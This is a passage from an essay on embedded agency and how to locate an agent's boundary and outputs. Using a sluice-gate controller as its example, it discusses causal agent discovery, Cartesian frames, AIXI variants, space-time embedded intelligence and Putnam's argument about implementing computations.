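A film shows only what the machine and the valley happened to do. The owners could learn more by interfering. If they push the gate open by hand and the code in the controller stays at 0, they know that the gate doesn't control the code, which the statistician couldn't tell from her table. They could also swap the leads on the motor and give the machine time to detect the change. A machine that is trying to keep a field watered will start sending a 0 where it used to send a 1, while the wire will still carry whatever the controller sends.

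Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this difference to test for decisions in *Discovering Agents*. They define an agent as a system that would change how it chooses if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to make a profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe may stop the water as well as a valve, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

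### A mouse on ice

The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse makes a choice *D* to go left or right. The floor is icy, so its final position *X* matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility *U* is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. A causal diagram has an arrow from *D* to *X* and another from *X* to *U*.

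This diagram doesn't mark *D* as a choice. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a mechanism variable for each of the three variables, written with a tilde, which determines how the original variable depends on its causes. $\tilde X$ is the chance of slipping, $\tilde U$ is where the cheese tends to be, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's rule for choosing. Experimenters can then set a variable for a single round, for example by carrying the mouse to the left square, which gives the mouse no chance to adapt. They can also change a mechanism, for example by putting the cheese mostly on the left from then on, and wait until the mouse's behaviour settles.

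The procedure starts by finding the arrows between mechanisms. The experimenters hold everything fixed except two variables, change one, and see whether the other responds. With the original numbers, going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 and going left gets it with probability 0.30, so the mouse goes right. If the experimenters cut the chance that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these probabilities swap and the mouse learns to go left, which gives an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. The probabilities also swap if the experimenters instead cut the chance that the mouse ends up where it intended to 0.25, which gives an arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$. Retraining the mouse affects neither the ice nor the cheese, so no arrows run the other way.

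The experimenters then separate what the mouse wants from what it merely uses. An arrow from the mechanism of a variable *W* to the mechanism of a variable *V* is terminal if it passes two tests:

1. *V*'s mechanism still responds to *W*'s after the experimenters have stopped *W* from affecting anything downstream.
2. *V*'s mechanism no longer responds once they have stopped *V* from affecting anything downstream.

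The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule passes both tests. Utility has no further effects to cut off, and if the experimenters place the mouse at random regardless of its choice, it has no reason to choose differently when the cheese moves. The arrow from the ice fails the first test, because if the mouse's chance of cheese no longer depends on where it lands, slipping makes no difference to the mouse. A variable counts as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and as a utility if one leaves it. So *D* is a decision, *U* is a utility, and *X* is an ordinary event.

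In the landowners' chain, the statistician had no way to choose between the wire and the motor. This procedure rules out both and identifies the code as the decision, because swapping the leads changes the rule that turns the day's measurements into a code but not the rule that turns the code into a voltage. The owners found this without being told which box was the controller.

### What the experimenters have to know

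Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram if several assumptions hold. Every agent must respond optimally to every change, and must not change its rule without a motive. The experimenters must be able to impose any fixed relation between a variable and its causes, in a way that the agent notices. They must also know how to measure and set each variable and each mechanism. For the sluice, the owners need to know how to make the gate shut on a 1, how to make it ignore the motor, and how to tell that they have succeeded, but they don't need any beliefs about aquifers.

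Somebody also has to sort the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms. Ryan Carey, commenting on the forum post in which zac_kenton (2022) announced the paper, wrote that the definition works well on diagrams where this division is already neat. It isn't always neat in the valley. The owners could treat frost as an event on some nights or as a lasting change in how the motor works, and the machine can adapt only to a lasting change.

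A machine that can't adapt has no decisions by this test. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, somebody converts a thermostat's heater into a cooler. The thermostat behaves as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting when training ends. If the owners' controller runs a fixed program, the decision the experiment detects may be the programmers' choice of what to install.

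The procedure can also merge two agents into one. When a person and a robot share a single utility, it assigns all their decisions to the same agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error for future work to correct. If the farmer and the machine had a wet field as their only goal, the procedure would treat the machine's code and the movements of the farmer's hands on a spade as outputs of one agent.

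The result also depends on which variables the modeller lists. Kenton and colleagues give an example with three variables: a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether its reading is correct. A modeller who lists all three finds that the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. If the blueprint is left out, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the reading is left out instead, the blueprint is still the decision but the thermometer becomes the goal. In general, when a real decision is missing from the list, the variables it directly affects are labelled as decisions instead. Kenton and colleagues conclude that "what is a decision or a utility node is frame-dependent", where a frame is a choice of variables. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (2024) therefore describes the method as finding agents "given a set of variables and under certain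 assumptions".

Suppose the farmer lists only the gate and the wetness of her field as variables. She runs the experiment correctly and finds that the gate's movement is the decision. The engineer also lists the code, and finds that the code is the decision. If he added a memory cell that settles the code a millisecond earlier, the experiment would identify that cell as the decision instead. The experiments would therefore not resolve the owners' quarrel after the night the motor froze, because each owner could cite one in support of their own view.

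This doesn't make every diagram acceptable. In one common design for a learning program, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates the reward each action will bring. A detailed diagram shows two agents, an actor that follows the critic's advice and a critic that tries to make its estimates accurate. A coarser diagram shows one agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both as correct at different levels of detail. They reject a diagram in which only the critic is an agent, because it wrongly implies that the program isn't trying to influence the world.

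### The gate as a table

If somebody has to choose a frame anyway, the owners could simply declare one and keep an exact record of what they chose. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, provide a notation for this. A Cartesian frame over a set *W* of possible worlds is a triple

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W.$$

*A* is the set of choices open to the agent, *E* is the set of states the environment can be in, and the dot is a function that gives the world that results from each pair of choice and state. A small frame fits in a table with a row for each choice and a column for each state. The theory assumes that the agent can freely choose any row. It gives no method for finding agents, and anyone can write down a frame for anything.

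The table shows what the agent can do. It can *ensure* an outcome if at least one row has that outcome in every column. It can *prevent* the outcome if at least one row has it in no column. It *controls* the outcome if it can do both.

Suppose the gate starts the night shut, and the only possible worlds are "open" and "shut". If the motor belongs to the environment, the frame is:

| | motor works | motor jammed |
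|---|---|---|
| **send 1** | open | shut |
| **send 0** | shut | shut |

The controller can prevent the gate from opening by sending a 0. But it can't ensure that the gate opens, because neither row has "open" in every column, so it doesn't control the gate.

If the motor belongs to the agent, its condition becomes part of what the agent chooses, and the environment has nothing left to vary:

| | the only environment |
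|---|---|
| **send 1, motor works** | open |
| **send 1, motor jammed** | shut |
| **send 0, motor works** | shut |
| **send 0, motor jammed** | shut |

The first row ensures that the gate opens and any other row prevents it, so this agent controls the gate. The metal, code and ice are the same in both tables. This change moves part of the environment into the agent, which Garrabrant and colleagues call internalizing. They call the reverse externalizing.

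They also treat rows with identical entries as one choice, since the agent has no way to make them lead to different worlds. Three of the four rows above contain only "shut", so the table shrinks to two rows, "open" and "shut". The codes are gone, leaving the farmer's list of actions. The engineer can therefore derive the farmer's list from his own by moving the motor across the boundary and deleting the duplicates, which explains their disagreement more exactly than either of them could after the frozen night.

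A different disagreement may not show up in the table, though. Suppose the engineer keeps the motor outside the machine but assumes that it never jams. He deletes the "motor jammed" column, which leaves "send 1" leading to "open" and "send 0" leading to "shut". Apart from the row names, this is the farmer's table. With only two possible worlds, "the motor is part of the machine" and "the motor always works" give the same table. To tell them apart, the owners need worlds that also record whether the motor jammed. The frame with the motor inside then has three different rows, one of which leads to a jam, and the frame with a perfect motor has two.

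Someone has to supply the set of possible worlds before drawing a table, and the contents of that set affect which boundaries the table can distinguish. Filling in the entries also requires knowing that a jammed motor leaves the gate shut. A Cartesian frame therefore records both a boundary and a small world model. Garrabrant and colleagues give a rule for moving from a detailed set of worlds to a coarser one, which assigns each detailed world to a coarse one and rewrites the entries accordingly. The reverse step has no unique result, because many detailed worlds fit the same coarse description.

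### Control without probabilities

The tables contain no probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave for further work. Requiring certainty causes the same problem here as it did for lists of things an agent is sure to succeed in doing. Suppose the owners add a column for a flood that sweeps away the whole installation and leaves the same ruined valley whatever the machine sends. Every row now includes the flood, so the agent can't ensure any outcome that excludes it or prevent any outcome that includes it. The agent therefore controls nothing, even if such a flood comes once in ten thousand years. If the engineer deletes the column on the ground that the flood won't happen, the table then depends on a claim about the valley.

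A frame also doesn't show which side is the agent. Garrabrant and colleagues define the dual of a frame, which swaps the agent with the environment and the table's rows with its columns. For the frame with the motor outside, the new table has the same pattern of entries. The motor can prevent the gate from opening by jamming, but it can't ensure that the gate opens, because the controller might send a 0. In the table, it therefore has exactly the controller's powers. The experiment with the mouse could distinguish them, since a motor doesn't learn to jam less often when the field is dry. The owners could use the experiment to find which part adapts and the table to record where they put everything else.

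*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) notes the same symmetry in Moore machines, simple models of devices with inputs, internal states and outputs, which researchers often use for both the agent and the environment. To break the symmetry, it puts the boundary between two levels inside the agent's system. The upper level has discrete states, while the lower level has continuous quantities and includes both the body and the environment. In the sluice, the code would be above the boundary, and the voltage, the motor and the whole valley would be below it. This makes the two sides different in kind, but a controller's memory also consists of voltages, so somebody still has to decide which of them count as a 0 and which as a 1.

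### Four ways to depend on a frame

Abel and colleagues argue from difficulties like these that agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of four commitments that the system itself doesn't settle. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and adopt four conditions for it, largely from earlier work by Barandiaran and others. The system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions in pursuit of that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets each condition requires one of the commitments, and a system has agency only if it meets all four conditions.

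Abel and colleagues claim that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries and, relying on Jiang, that important quantities change with the choice. A learning program might include its random number generator and every layer of its neural network, or only the last few layers. One could object that each boundary picks out a different system. A table is longer with its extra leaf in place, but this doesn't make length relative to a frame. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and don't try to refute it, replying that their argument also rests on the other three conditions. The objection changes little for the landowners, who still need to pick one of several systems, however the difference between them is described.

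The claim about the source of action is harder to assess. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of its fall, while a bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats. To make this precise, Abel and colleagues turn to the causal test in *Discovering Agents*, whose result depends on the chosen variables. They claim that in some cases the test finds an agent with one plausible set of variables and none with another. The thermometer example doesn't establish this, because all three modellers find a decision and differ only on where it is.

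A case of the kind Abel and colleagues need is easy to construct. If the experimenters list the mouse's choice but leave out both its position and the cheese, they find no decision, because nothing on their list gives the mouse a reason to adapt. But this is a poor argument for relativity, because the experimenters missed the agent by leaving out what it was trying to get. The claim depends on the word "plausible", and Abel and colleagues don't say what makes a set of variables plausible.

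Their other two claims concern goals and adaptation. Any system with outputs can be described as pursuing some goal, since even a thermostat stuck at 20 °C behaves as if its goal were to output "20 °C". One therefore needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Similarly, a fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself must change. The test in *Discovering Agents* requires the rule to change, so the thermostat fails it.

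Abel and colleagues describe their arguments as purely philosophical. They offer no rigorous definition of a reference frame and no formal proof that agency depends on one, and they name both as the next steps. They also say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

### Frames that predict better

Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that agency depends on a frame. The speed of a train depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train. This is not a problem, because each measurement has a definite answer and a simple rule converts one into the other. Some frames may also be better than others. They themselves mention a candidate principle, which is to choose the frame that predicts or explains the most. They take it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is useful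 to treat certain systems as agents.

The owners could try this on a hundred dry nights, ten of them frosty. Suppose the gate opens on the ninety mild nights and stays shut on the frosty ones. The engineer says that the machine sent a 1 every night and the motor jammed in the frost. The farmer, who counts the motor as part of the machine, says that the machine opens the gate on dry nights but prefers it shut in a frost. Both accounts fit all hundred nights. Then somebody wraps the motor in a heating blanket, and the machine gets no information about the change. The engineer predicts that the gate will open on the next frosty night, and the farmer predicts that it won't. If it opens, the farmer can say that the machine prefers the gate shut in a frost only when its motor is cold, but her account then includes a motor with its own behaviour, and she is describing the valley much as the engineer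 does.

Wrong predictions can therefore count against a frame, at least when the predictions cover interventions as well as ordinary nights. This is a good answer to the claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary, but it doesn't leave the owners with a single frame. Two engineers who agree about every link in the chain will predict the same events, even if one calls the code the output and the other calls the gate's movement the output. They will still assign different values to "open", 9 and 10 in the earlier example. The difference between two neighbouring points on the chain disappears only when the link between them never fails, and somebody has to know that it never fails.

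Several works from 2026 try to make the comparison of frames more exact. For a given interface of actions and observations, *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines an ideal predictive model of the environment, which predicts observations from actions, and a matching model of the agent, which predicts actions from observations. Each interface poses a different prediction problem, so building these models for every possible interface and keeping the one that allows the best predictions would not necessarily find the right boundary. The easiest output to predict would be one that never changes, such as the colour of the controller's box.

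*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) gives criteria for ranking boundaries. The environment may influence the inside only through the boundary variables, and a boundary ranks lower if it exposes unnecessary internal detail or tracks irrelevant fluctuations outside. Among the descriptions that qualify, the most physically meaningful is the one that gives the agent the highest scores on the paper's own measures of intelligence and consciousness. This would settle the choice of boundary for anyone who accepts those measures, but the farmer might reasonably ask why they should determine where her sluice machine ends. The paper also treats identifying the system as a modelling decision, and the scores depend on how the agent and the environment evolve together, which is what a world model describes.

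A third possibility is to prefer the boundary that gives the agent the most control. Researchers measure control by empowerment, the largest number of bits that an agent's choice of actions can convey to something outside it. Suppose the motor jams at random one night in ten. If the motor is in the environment, the controller's choice of code can convey at most about 0.76 bits a night through the position of the gate. If the motor is in the agent, the agent can convey a full bit. Maximising empowerment would thus favour the farmer's boundary, but for a bad reason, because the gain comes entirely from counting the jam as something the machine selects.

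*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) gives an example of this error in a small simulated world where an outside schedule drives some of the changes. If the modeller wrongly treats the schedule as the agent's action, the agent appears to have 1 bit of control, but it has none when the schedule is correctly treated as part of the state or as noise. The modeller can therefore use a control score to reject a frame only after establishing which variables the agent really selects. Tsiokos also states that all his measurements are relative to the chosen outputs, level of detail and length of time, though he considers these part of specifying the system and not an arbitrary effect of the observer.

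In a simulation, the programmer knows which changes come from a schedule. The landowners would have to find out by changing what a jam leads to and checking whether the motor then jams more or less often. If jams made the field wetter and the motor still jammed one night in ten, the farmer would have good evidence that the machine doesn't choose its jams. To accept that evidence, she would have to start keeping a record of the motor.

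## Agents that predict their own outputs

The machine could keep that record itself and include its own codes in it. It would then learn a single model that predicts its codes along with everything else that happens in the valley, such as the frost. If this worked, the machine would learn where it ends and what its output channel is, so its owners wouldn't have to specify either.

Hutter's AIXI shows what a designer has to supply when an agent can't learn this. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) writes the result of running such a program *q* as

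$$o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m = U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m),$$

where *U* is a universal computer, the *a*s are AIXI's actions, and each observation *o* comes with a reward *r*. An observation and its reward together form a percept. Each extra bit in a program halves its starting weight, and a program drops out once it predicts a wrong percept. AIXI then picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. The programs take these actions as input and never predict them, so the designer has to supply the list.

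AIXI can still learn about some threats to itself. Laurent Orseau explains in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), that such an agent can predict that a falling anvil will destroy its sensors and effectors, if these belong to the environment, and that its actions will have no effect afterwards. But the part that chooses the actions has to be unbreakable, and safe from heat, magnetism and anyone who might edit its code. Soares's thermometer game breaks that condition, as would a repairman who could alter that part.

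### One sequence for codes and readings

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct way to put AIXI inside its world. Their agent, joint AIXI, writes its history as one sequence of action, percept, action, percept, and considers every program that could generate the whole of it. The programs now have to predict the actions too. To evaluate an action $a_t$ after a history *h*, joint AIXI uses the ordinary conditional probability of each percept $e_t$,

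$$\xi(e_t \mid h, a_t) = \frac{\xi(h\, a_t\, e_t)}{\xi(h\, a_t)},$$

where ξ is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

This change turns the agent's own action into evidence about the world. Suppose the sluice machine has two equally likely hypotheses. In the first, it has a sound motor and a bold program, so it sends a 1 on 90% of days, and a 1 opens the gate 90% of the time. In the second, it has a worn motor and a cautious program, so it sends a 1 on 10% of days, and a 1 opens the gate half the time. AIXI would weight the two motors equally and estimate that a 1 opens the gate with probability 0.70. Joint AIXI also treats sending a 1 as evidence for the bold program, and therefore for the sound motor. This raises the probability of the sound motor to 90%, and the estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86.

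Sending a 1 has had no effect on the motor. Schwarz's Jack would make the same mistake if he hired the limousine because only rich people hire them. Wyeth and Hutter describe joint AIXI's reasoning as a kind of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that one would be most pleased to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory instead ranks actions by what they cause.

### A world that copies

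Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in a very simple world, where the agent sends 0 or 1, observes nothing, and gets a reward equal to the number it sent. A person would see the pattern within a minute and send 1 from then on.

AIXI easily learns that each reward matches its action. It gives the copying program some starting weight, say one in a thousand, and that program never makes a wrong prediction. The probability AIXI gives to the whole run of rewards therefore can't fall below one in a thousand, however long the run, so AIXI must eventually predict almost every reward with near certainty. Joint AIXI has no such lower bound, because Wyeth and Hutter, adapting a theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), prove that for some sequence of actions the probability it gives to the run of rewards shrinks towards zero. On that sequence, the probability it gives to the next reward matching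 the action is infinitely often below one by at least some fixed amount.

An adversary has to choose the actions, and no program can compute the sequence it chooses. Wyeth and Hutter allow for an adversary because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any program it considers. None of its hypotheses describes a world that contains joint AIXI, so its model doesn't restrict where its actions come from.

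Joint AIXI is unsure whether the record will continue, but it does not expect the opposite reward. Some programs print an action and then nothing more, so the model assigns some probability to the record ending there. Suppose it gives 0.6 to the matching reward, 0.001 to the other reward and 0.399 to no further entry. Normalising divides each reward's probability by the total for both, so the matching reward gets 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised predictions converge on the truth in every computable deterministic world where the record never ends, whoever picks the actions. These worlds include the copying world and the adversary's sequence, so all the lasting doubt in those two cases must have been about whether the record would end.

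Wyeth and Hutter think the repair is unlikely to extend to worlds that involve chance, though they leave the question open. The theorem therefore does not cover a motor that jams at random one night in ten. Their negative result is also narrow, because in use joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce the adversary's sequence. Nobody knows whether it would behave well in ordinary worlds. They also mention a variant that keeps the joint programs but reweights them only by how well they predict percepts. Like AIXI, this variant has a floor in the copying world.

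None of these results would help the owners with their original problem, because joint AIXI's record already assigns odd positions to actions and even positions to percepts. The machine learns which symbols tend to appear in the odd positions, but someone has already decided that those positions hold its own actions and which symbols are allowed there. Naming is still given, and so is much of locating, since an engineer has to connect the right line to the recorder at every odd tick. If the engineer connected the gate's position sensor there by mistake, the machine would plan as though it could select "open".

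### A machine among its own hypotheses

Joint AIXI can't appear in its own hypotheses, which is its most awkward feature. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* announces a way to avoid this problem. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the same device.

Such an oracle can avoid contradiction by answering at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program outputs 1 more than half the time, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. If it answers yes half the time and no half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the oracle's definition allows either answer at that value.

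A version of AIXI with access to a reflective oracle still has a fixed list of actions, but it can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Its hypotheses can then describe the process that produces its own choices, so there is no reason to treat those choices as an adversary's. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent approach to embeddedness. Their main objection is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how it would handle improving its own program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds that all the agents in such a world must use the same oracle, whose answers have in effect been made consistent in advance.

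Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about both its environment and its own policy. It updates its beliefs about the environment from percepts, and its separate beliefs about its policy from its actions. It looks one step ahead and assumes that afterwards it will act as its beliefs about its policy predict. In the example of the two motors, sending a 1 would show it that it is probably the bold program, but it would learn nothing about the motor, so its estimate would stay at 0.70. Self-AIXI predicts its own outputs, but its designer decides before it starts what counts as the agent and what counts as the valley.

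*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes that line from the agent's beliefs. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each of which generates both actions and percepts, so the estimate for the gate goes back up to 0.86. The paper defends this by arguing that no choice comes from outside the universe. Treating an action as an intervention would ignore what it reveals about other machines running similar programs. The paper's main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that takes its own choice as evidence of its copy's choice will cooperate.

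This argument works well for copies but poorly for motors. What the machine does tonight is evidence of what its copy does tonight, and it can't do one thing while making the copy do another. But the motor was already sound or worn before the machine chose anything. The difference may not matter much in the long run, because the paper also proves that the agent's predictions converge on the true ones if the universe it lives in is among its hypotheses. The machine would be overconfident on the first day, but after a few weeks of watching the gate it would know which motor it had.

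To choose an action, the agent splits its model of the universe into a self-model, which gives the probability of each action, and an environment model, which gives the probability of each percept after an action. It then drops the self-model and finds the policy that does best against the environment model. In the paper, this policy is called the embedded best response. The split is easy because the agent starts with a history already identified as its own, in which actions and percepts alternate and come from two given lists. So even an agent with no prior view about where the boundary lies between itself and the rest of the universe must be given the record of its own actions.

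### Actions the machine never takes

The embedded best response needs a prediction for every action, including those the agent is sure it won't take. For these, the conditional probability is 0/0, as it was for Emmy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore requires a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the model gives every possible history a probability above zero. Adding one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

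The fraction is then defined, but it can be as untrustworthy as Emmy's was. Suppose the machine shuts the gate in a frost under all of its serious hypotheses, but also assigns a probability of one in a thousand to a universe where codes and gate positions are independent coin tosses. Conditioning on sending a 1 in a frost eliminates every serious hypothesis, because none of them allows it. Only the coin-toss universe remains, so the machine assigns a probability of 0.5 to the gate opening, a number that doesn't depend on ice or motors.

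An agent can also get stuck in its usual behaviour if it believes that departing from it would be a sign of living in a bad universe, because it then never tests that belief. The paper proves that for any deterministic policy and environment, there are beliefs that make that policy the best response. Trying actions at random would correct such beliefs, but it could also wreck the machine.

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* works out exactly how much can be inferred about untaken actions from a joint model. It starts from the full probabilities of what an agent and its environment do together. These determine the chance of each observation after any action the agent sometimes takes in a given situation. They determine nothing about what would follow an action the agent never takes there, and the paper's restricted model returns a special failure symbol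 from then on.

In the paper's example, the environment holds a hidden bit. Action 0 replaces the bit with a fair coin toss, action 1 keeps it, and after either action the agent gets a noisy reading. If the reading is wrong 10% of the time, the hidden bit is 1 with probability 0.9 after one reading of 1, 0.988 after two, and 0.9986 after three. The bit can be kept any number of times, so readings can accumulate without limit, and a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states. But the agent in the example resets the bit, keeps it once or twice, and resets it again. A model of the agent and environment interacting needs only five states, and the restricted model of the environment needs those five plus a failure state.

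The smaller model uses fewer resources because it has no prediction for keeping the bit three times in a row. This is fine for somebody who only wants to forecast what the machine will do. But the owners want to compare sending a 1 with sending a 0, often on nights when the machine always sends a 0. Even a very long record wouldn't show what would happen if it sent a 1 on those nights. Each owner would have to estimate that from beliefs about the valley, the engineer from what he knows about ice and the farmer from what she remembers of other winters.

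### Only bits on a tape

All of these agents have a place in the record that belongs to their actions. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove it in two steps. They first store the agent's program and memory inside the environment. At each moment the agent proposes what its next program should be, and the environment decides what it actually becomes. Since the environment can write anything into the agent's memory, including whatever used to count as an observation, there is no longer any need for a separate protocol of actions and observations. They then let the environment do the agent's computing as well. All that is left of the agent is a string of bits $\pi_t$ that the environment produces at each step *t*, and the value of a history up to that point is

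$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

ρ gives the probability of each string given the strings before it, *u* is the utility of the history, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step *t*. The best agent is the starting string with the highest value among those up to some maximum length.

Orseau and Ring use the Game of Life as one illustration. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart, and utility is 1 as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy it. The best starting square may be one that learns to dodge or block gliders, but nothing in the definition marks any cell as its output. The heart may also drift away from the original cells. Orseau and Ring accept that the boundary "may quickly blur or disappear" once agent and environment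 interact, and that the later strings are best understood as showing whichever part of the world the utility function evaluates.

Someone still has to fix the utility function, the weights, the maximum length of the starting string and the place where it goes. The last two together amount to an output channel for the programmers, who choose a string up to the maximum length and write it into memory. Orseau and Ring similarly remark that only the processes that define the initial program exercise genuine choice, and they add that the programmers are part of the environment too. This list of actions is quite attractive for the landowners because, even if they can't agree on what the machine does once it is running, they could agree that one of them will write a thousand bits onto a particular chip before it starts. But they would then have to choose among 2^1000 possible strings, and ranking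 even two of them requires ρ, which is a model of everything that happens afterwards.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the model is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. In the 2013 interview, Orseau had already answered a similar objection from people who worried that a block of bits leaves out the essence of an agent, which is to deal with inputs and outputs. He replied that an advanced system may copy itself and spread over many computers and robots, and asked how anyone could then identify it as a single entity. He said that if the framework is hard to use, the difficulty comes from the real world.

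Both sides have a point, because they want different things from a theory. Orseau and Ring describe the situation correctly, and a theory that assumed a clearly defined output channel would be wrong about a system that had copied itself. But they admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that their framework offers no way to compute ρ because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. AIXI can at least correct its model by comparing predicted percepts with real ones. Orseau and Ring also concede that hiding the interaction makes it harder to reason about what the agent does, and this is mostly what the owners of a sluice gate want to reason about.

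### The value a computation returns

Another way to deal with an agent that copies itself is to define its output without mentioning any physical location. Suppose the owners write a program *f* that takes the day's readings *x* and returns 0 or 1. They could define the machine's output as the value *f(x)*. This value is a mathematical fact, like the thousandth digit of pi, and it doesn't depend on which chip computes it or on whether any chip does.

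In 2009 Wei Dai proposed a decision theory, later called updateless decision theory, in which the agent is a program that considers other programs, each of which could be the world. For each value it might return on a given input, the agent works out what would follow in those worlds if a program like itself returned that value on that input. It then returns the value with the best consequences. In her infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021), Vanessa Kosoy also tries to define when the physical world is running a program. Each of her hypotheses covers both the state of the world and the results of all programs. Roughly, the world runs a program if the world's state would have been different had the program's result been different.

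The benefit of treating a controller's output as *f(x)*, the value its program *f* returns for readings *x*, is clearest when someone copies the hardware. Suppose the owners install the same program at a second gate further up the same channel, and both controllers get the same readings. If both gates open, the fields get water (worth 10). If only one opens, water backs up behind the other and does damage (worth −5). If neither opens, nothing happens (worth 0). A controller that treats its output as the voltage on its own wire has to predict what the other will do. If it gives the other gate a 0.1 probability of opening, opening its own gate is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 and keeping it shut is worth 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5, so it keeps the gate shut. The other controller reasons the same way, and the fields stay dry. If the controllers instead treat their output as *f(x)*, returning 1 (open)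 is worth 10 and returning 0 (shut) is worth 0, because both gates do whatever *f* returns, so both gates open.

The definition also handles overwriting. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a repairman has replaced the program at the upper gate with one that always sends a 0. That controller no longer runs *f*, so nothing it does is the machine's output, even though it puts voltages on the same wire. Returning 1 is now worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, still better than returning 0. AIXI can't represent this possibility, because in all its hypotheses the next action comes from AIXI. A hidden circuit like the one Koon's argument suggested for the gate machine can stop a chip from finishing the calculation but can't change what *f* returns.

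Like the agent in Soares's deterministic world, *f* has only one possible output on a given input. If *f(x)* is 1, then "*f(x)* is 0" is a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Schwarz's tags avoid this problem by adding a dimension to the space of possibilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes this objection to functional decision theory, a close relative of Dai's proposal, and says that nobody has given such logical counterfactuals a proper mathematical definition. Its own agents are uncertain about which program they are running, so each action is compatible with some universe they believe possible. This uncertainty is a fair substitute for logical counterfactuals while it lasts, but an agent that knew its own program would again be conditioning on something it could rule out by running the program.

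If the engineer tests the program on his laptop with the same readings, the laptop also computes *f(x)*. The number on his screen is then as much the machine's output as the movement of the gate is, and a program that chose well would have to consider both.

### Does a gatepost run the program?

An owner who defines the output as a value no longer has to identify a wire. But to work out the value's effects, she has to answer the question of which things in the valley compute *f*. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that this question has no useful answer, because nearly every object can be said to run nearly any computation.

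His argument concerns finite automata, simple devices that move among a fixed list of states by fixed rules. One such automaton alternates between states A and B. A gatepost can be described as doing the same between noon and four minutes past. The post is always warming, cooling or drying a little, so its exact physical condition differs in each of the four minutes. If these conditions are numbered 1 to 4, "A" can be defined as being in condition 1 or 3, and "B" as being in condition 2 or 4. The post then goes from A to B to A to B, as the automaton does. Similar definitions can be given for any other sequence of states, including the states a controller goes through as it works out *f(x)*.

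Putnam's result in this form is about automata with no inputs or outputs. If someone specifies physically what counts as an input and an output, an object must at least respond to the inputs with the right outputs, and a gatepost won't. This would not help the owners much, because they hoped to locate the outputs by finding the computation, and now they need to know where the outputs are to avoid finding the computation everywhere. Block's example of the Bolivian economy leads to the same conclusion.

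In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers first objects that Putnam's definitions cover only what happened in those four minutes. To run the automaton, the post would also have to go from A to B if it were in A on a colder day or after somebody kicked it, and nothing about the post guarantees that. Chalmers concedes that this stronger requirement isn't quite enough, because an object with a reliable clock and a dial that held its setting could meet it for any automaton without inputs.

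He therefore also requires structure. A real program's state has many parts, such as memory cells, and each part's next value depends on the current values of others. To run the program, an object must have a separate physical part for each of these, and the physical parts must affect one another according to the program's rules. The rules must hold for every combination of values, including those that never occur, and ten cells with two values each have 1,024 combinations. A gatepost fails this condition however someone defines its states, while a working controller meets it because its makers designed its circuits to do so.

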